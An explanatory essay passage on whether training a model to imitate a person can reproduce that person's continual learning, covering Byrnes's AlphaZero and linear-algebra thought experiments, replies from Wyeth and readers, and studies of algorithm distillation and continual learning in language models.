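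Models can learn to recover from errors by imitation if the recordings include such recoveries. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained agents on a teacher's long command-line sessions and varied how much of each session they used. Agents trained on only the opening stretch tended to stop too early. Those trained on a medium length learned to recover from errors productively, while those trained on the longest kept going when they should have stopped. The best results came from training on the openings first, then adding only the later parts to which the agent already assigned a fairly high probability. With sessions of up to 16,000 tokens, this method raised the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14.

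Stopping early and persisting too long are both faults in an agent that has to finish a job, but an emulation should stop when the person would have, even if another hour would have finished the task. Rewarding the model for finishing would train it not to give up where the person would, so the method that keeps a model on course for longest could also make it less like the person.

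## Whether imitating a learner produces a learner

After a year at a firm, a trainee accountant can do things she couldn't do at the start. An emulation of her that still worked like a trainee would no longer match her, even if it had never made an obvious mistake. To keep matching her, the emulation would need continual learning, which most current AI systems lack. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence.

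Some imitators learn in a small way. Dezfouli and colleagues trained recurrent networks on people's button presses. The networks' weights were fixed during the game, yet the networks came to favour the button that gave better rewards. But in games like that, a few numbers can represent most of what there is to learn. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that pure imitation won't reproduce the learning that turns a beginner into an expert.

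### Copying a player and copying how it improves

Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. If the clerk's bank starts to allow overdrafts of up to £10, he can keep track of the new rule with a note on his desk. But no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old do the work of a leading expert of thirty-five, because the expert's brain has changed since the age of fifteen.

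One of his main examples is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. For each move, it searched ahead with thousands of calls to a network of about 30 million weights. It then adjusted those weights based on who won, and repeated this over tens of millions of games.

A network can easily learn to copy a finished AlphaZero from its moves, as Maia learned from people's, but copying the way AlphaZero improves is much harder. Suppose engineers train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. They then train a transformer on the full record of AlphaZero's training and freeze the transformer's weights. With more training, AlphaZero could reach 3500, far above any human. Byrnes is confident that the transformer couldn't get there just by playing more games.

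The record contains no play above 2500, so the transformer would have to find better moves than those it was shown. Averaging out its teacher's mistakes would help a little, as it did for Maia, but that improvement soon stops. After that, the transformer would have to play games and learn from the results. AlphaZero stores what it learns in its weights, whereas the transformer would have to store something equivalent in its activations and update it after every game. This amounts to running one learning algorithm inside another.

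Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program, including AlphaZero, and settling on the one that produced the record. But training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can compute, so his claim is about what is practical. He says that we have to run a large learning algorithm to find out what it will know after millions of steps, and then we are no longer imitating it.

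Imitating a learner is hard largely because learning steps can depend on one another. Each of AlphaZero's updates starts from the weights that the previous update left, and a transformer's layers limit how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. Some kinds of learning avoid this limit, such as Q-learning, where the running value equals a weighted sum of past rewards. A transformer could compute that sum all at once, however many trials there were. Nobody knows a similar formula for millions of updates to a deep network. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few such updates in its activations, so it might match what people work out in a minute, but not what they work out over years.

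### A model that has never met linear algebra

In another of Byrnes's thought experiments, engineers remove linear algebra, and everything that relies on it, from a language model's training data. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask it hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

His reason is that the concepts build on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, and a reader can't understand that without knowing how a matrix acts on a vector. A student might need weeks to get comfortable with matrices, but that learning changes her brain before she reads the chapter on eigenvectors. The model's weights stay the same, so on every forward pass it has to work up from matrices to eigenvectors within a fixed number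 of layers.

One reader replied that written notes remove this limit, because the model could explain matrices to itself and build on the explanation. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's notes are just more text that it has to make sense of from scratch.

A model that knew only arithmetic could follow the textbook's rule to apply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the vector (1, 1), get (3, 3), and note that the matrix triples (1, 1). It could then use the note to work out that a hundred applications multiply the vector by 3¹⁰⁰, without returning to the rule. The note makes the later work much shorter, but the model still has to think of looking for such a vector when a question doesn't mention one. Byrnes grants that a model can carry out a procedure it doesn't understand. The disagreement is about how much understanding a note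 can contain, which argument alone won't settle.

The same reader suggested that the activations a transformer stores as it reads could replace weight updates. After the model reads a good explanation of matrices, the stored activations might help it on a later pass as much as a change in the weights would. However, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous positions. The early layers therefore can't use the model's fullest representation of matrices, which is in its last layers, on the next pass, whereas training can build a concept into any layer. The reader accepted this limit and agreed that current models are bad at learning new concepts this way, but thought reinforcement learning could make them better at it.

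Byrnes says that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Removing all linear algebra from the training text would be hard, because so much writing on physics, statistics and computing relies on it. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before the invention of matrices, but there is much less of that text, and a weak model might fail for other reasons.

His indirect evidence is open to other explanations. He points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle with unusual private codebases. But more data would also help a model that could learn well from its prompt, and a large codebase is difficult partly because of its length. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee understanding either. The models fine-tuned on invented facts still couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps.

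Another reader objected that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models doing programming tasks that take people eight hours. Byrnes replied that such tasks require little new learning from a model trained on about two billion lines of code, which a person reading day and night would need about a hundred years to finish. This is a fair reason not to treat METR's time horizons as evidence of continual learning. It also makes his view harder to test, because he can attribute almost any success to recombining what the model had already learned in training.

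### Retraining and Wyeth's answer

Engineers could let a model work for a few months, collect its best results and notes, and use them to train the next version. Byrnes replies that the learning would then come from the engineers' procedure for choosing data and changing weights, not from imitation.

An emulation that engineers train further may not learn what the person would have learned, because the engineers' procedure has its own standard for what to keep. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts. If engineers then train it to raise its score, it will quickly stop being nice. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation wouldn't cover this later training.

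Wyeth expects better methods to imitate people faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn, and he doesn't want to add another objective. When Byrnes put the AlphaZero test to him, Wyeth first said that the transformer would certainly fail, then explained that he had meant current methods. He thinks a future imitator could succeed if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero. It might store what it learned in very rich internal activity, or by changing its own weights in a way it had learned through imitation. He doubts text in the prompt would be enough.

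Another participant described how a language model might improve at Go by writing out its own search. A board has 361 points, so a model could write down a position and a value for each point in several hundred tokens. It could list the 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each, which gives 196 positions, then use their values to correct its estimate of the first position. Byrnes had no particular objection, because his point was that something has to update the model's weights, and this scheme does.

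The two came closest to agreement when Byrnes restated Wyeth's idea. If engineers have written down a family of learning algorithms that differ only in adjustable settings, and the person's way of learning belongs to that family, imitation could find the right settings. Psychologists already do this on a small scale when they fit the learning rate of a Q-learning model to someone's choices. If a rate of 0.2 predicts the choices best, the model with that rate can go on learning from rewards the person never received.

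Wyeth accepted this description and conceded that researchers would need a very good continual learning algorithm before they could imitate a learner. So imitation could adapt a general learner to one person, but somebody would have to invent that learner first. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automated searches over learning algorithms choose among options that can be described in about 100 bits, far fewer than it takes to write out a learning algorithm. A family of algorithms broad enough to include the human brain's would be much larger.

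### Training on whole learning histories

The best-known experiment on imitating a learner, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), predates this debate. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each learner's observations, actions and rewards, from its first attempts to expert play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of the history before it. Since the learner improves over the history, the best prediction is often a slightly better action than the ones the transformer has just seen.

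In one task, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid looking for a goal it can't see. It gets a reward when it reaches the goal and returns to the centre after 20 steps. The goal stays in the same place throughout one history but differs between histories. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Another task is a maze that the agent sees as images.

After training, the researchers froze the transformer's weights and let it play with no examples in its context. It improved with practice in every environment, over tests of 1,000 attempts in the grids and 160 in the maze. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, so training on the record of learning mattered. The variety of training tasks also mattered. Models trained on 18 or fewer versions of the key-and-door task learned nothing in new versions, those trained on 37 to 151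 learned a little, and the best were trained on at least 1,212.

These runs were much longer than the transformer's memory. It needed a context of two to four attempts to learn well, and older attempts dropped out as new ones came in, so by the thousandth it could have kept only what the last few showed. That is enough to hold the location of a goal, but not what a person learns over twenty years in a profession.

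A critic of the paper pointed out that a simple rule could explain the results in the plain grid: if the context includes a reward, go back to where it happened, and otherwise wander. This would also explain why training on expert play failed, because experts always reach the goal and never show what to do after an attempt without a reward. An agent following this rule can find a hidden goal but can't learn anything else. The critic would have been more impressed if a model trained on the plain grid had learned the key-and-door task.

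A test with ten slot machines gives slightly stronger evidence. The rewards were usually on odd-numbered machines in training and on even-numbered machines in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it hadn't just memorised which machines pay. But a model that had only learned to try the machines and stay with one that pays would also pass this test.

The transformer almost certainly didn't reproduce the steps of the original algorithm in the grids. There, 100 copies of the original agent learned together, but each saved history the transformer read covered only one of them. That copy had improved partly because of the other 99 copies' experience, which its history left out. The transformer also needed less practice than the original algorithm, although the original ended up slightly better. Faster learning is an advantage in a useful agent, but an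 emulation that learned in an afternoon what took the person a month would be a poor copy of that person.

Byrnes thinks this line of research confuses learning what the teacher learned with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend struggle with a video game for an hour may then win in five minutes by using the friend's strategy. As a better test, he proposes cutting off the training histories while the teacher is still improving and seeing whether the student goes on to beat the best play in them. This would be a small-scale version of the AlphaZero test, and he had not seen a paper in which a model passed it.

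### Later versions of the experiment

More recent work has extended the method to harder tasks and longer histories, but the results described here don't settle Byrnes's objection. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses a network that carries a running state forward, which suits long sequences. Its training data includes only some of the teacher's attempts, and leaving out too many can prevent the student from learning. In the paper's main learning curves, Byrnes found no case where the student did better than the teacher's attempts in its context.

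*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the trained model as first inferring which task it faces, then acting as the original algorithm would on that task. Recognising one of a family of tasks is much easier than discovering a strategy that no teacher has used. Even tests of unfamiliar conditions can use tasks similar to those in training. For example, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes training layouts arranged around the centre and test layouts arranged around the edges.

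What the model learns also depends on the histories. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), histories from a strong learner on unchanging tasks may not teach a model to notice when a task changes. The survey also covers noise distillation, in which researchers make artificial histories by adding less and less noise to the actions of an existing agent. The agent doesn't learn during such a history, so a model that improves after training on it can't have copied a learning algorithm. It may have learned only that later attempts should be better than earlier ones.

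A stronger experiment would also record how the teacher's weights changed, so that a model could learn to imitate those updates. Researchers can do this with an artificial learner, but for a person they would need recordings of lasting changes in the brain, not just the brain activity that Wyeth suggests using.

### When new knowledge has to go into the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a language model as its tasks or the facts changed. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions or notes, some changed its weights, and others compressed information into small added components or temporary changes. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which answered without writing out its reasoning. In the table, self-distillation means training the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

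| What changed | What helped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in a row | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting score on all three | One prompt method gained almost 40% on finance questions, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage |
| Facts on Wikipedia, month by month | Rewriting the prompt gave the largest gains on changed facts; reinforcement learning gave smaller gains | The prompt method's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and self-distillation's from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
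| Share prices after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Prompt methods and reinforcement learning got worse on later years |

A fourth test used chains of linked tasks in an email app, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A 32-billion-weight model completed 32.4% of three-step chains without notes from earlier runs and 46.5% with them. The 8-billion-weight model failed all chains of three or more steps until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful runs. It then completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones.

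The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings. This supports Byrnes's view that notes don't fully replace changes to the weights, at least for a small model. The researchers acknowledge that larger models that reason in writing might make better use of notes. The study doesn't test the linear algebra prediction, because none of the tasks required a new system of concepts. The share-price test is a flawed test of predicting the future, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training text probably covers those years.

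Updating the weights by self-distillation also halved the model's score on facts that had stayed the same. A person who hears that a friend has moved doesn't usually become confused about where everyone else lives. An emulation would have to meet an even stricter standard, because it should remember and forget the same things as the person.

Other researchers now use the term "continual learning" more broadly than Byrnes does. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a shift from changing weights to improving whole systems, including their memories and skill libraries. Such a system may be very useful without learning as a person does.

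### New mathematics

Mathematics may be a test of whether models can build new concepts. In March 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. A reader pointed to a new system that seemed to progress as human mathematicians do. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

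Lean's check is independent of the model and very good evidence that a proof is valid, but it can't show whether the proof contains a useful new idea. The same distinction applies to the famous geometry problem that OpenAI's model solved two months later. The solution is evidence that models can do more than repeat known results, and Byrnes didn't claim otherwise. To judge whether it required a new concept, mathematicians would have to look at the proof and at what others manage to do with it.

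Such results can't show that imitating mathematicians produces a mathematician, because leading reasoning models also learn from rewards, but they could still be relevant to Byrnes's claim about notes. Suppose a model with fixed weights defines a new concept early in a long run and then uses it to solve a series of problems. Researchers could give it more problems of the same kind, both with its full notes and with the definition and everything based on it removed. If it succeeded only with the full notes, they would contain new understanding of the kind Byrnes thinks has to be in the weights.
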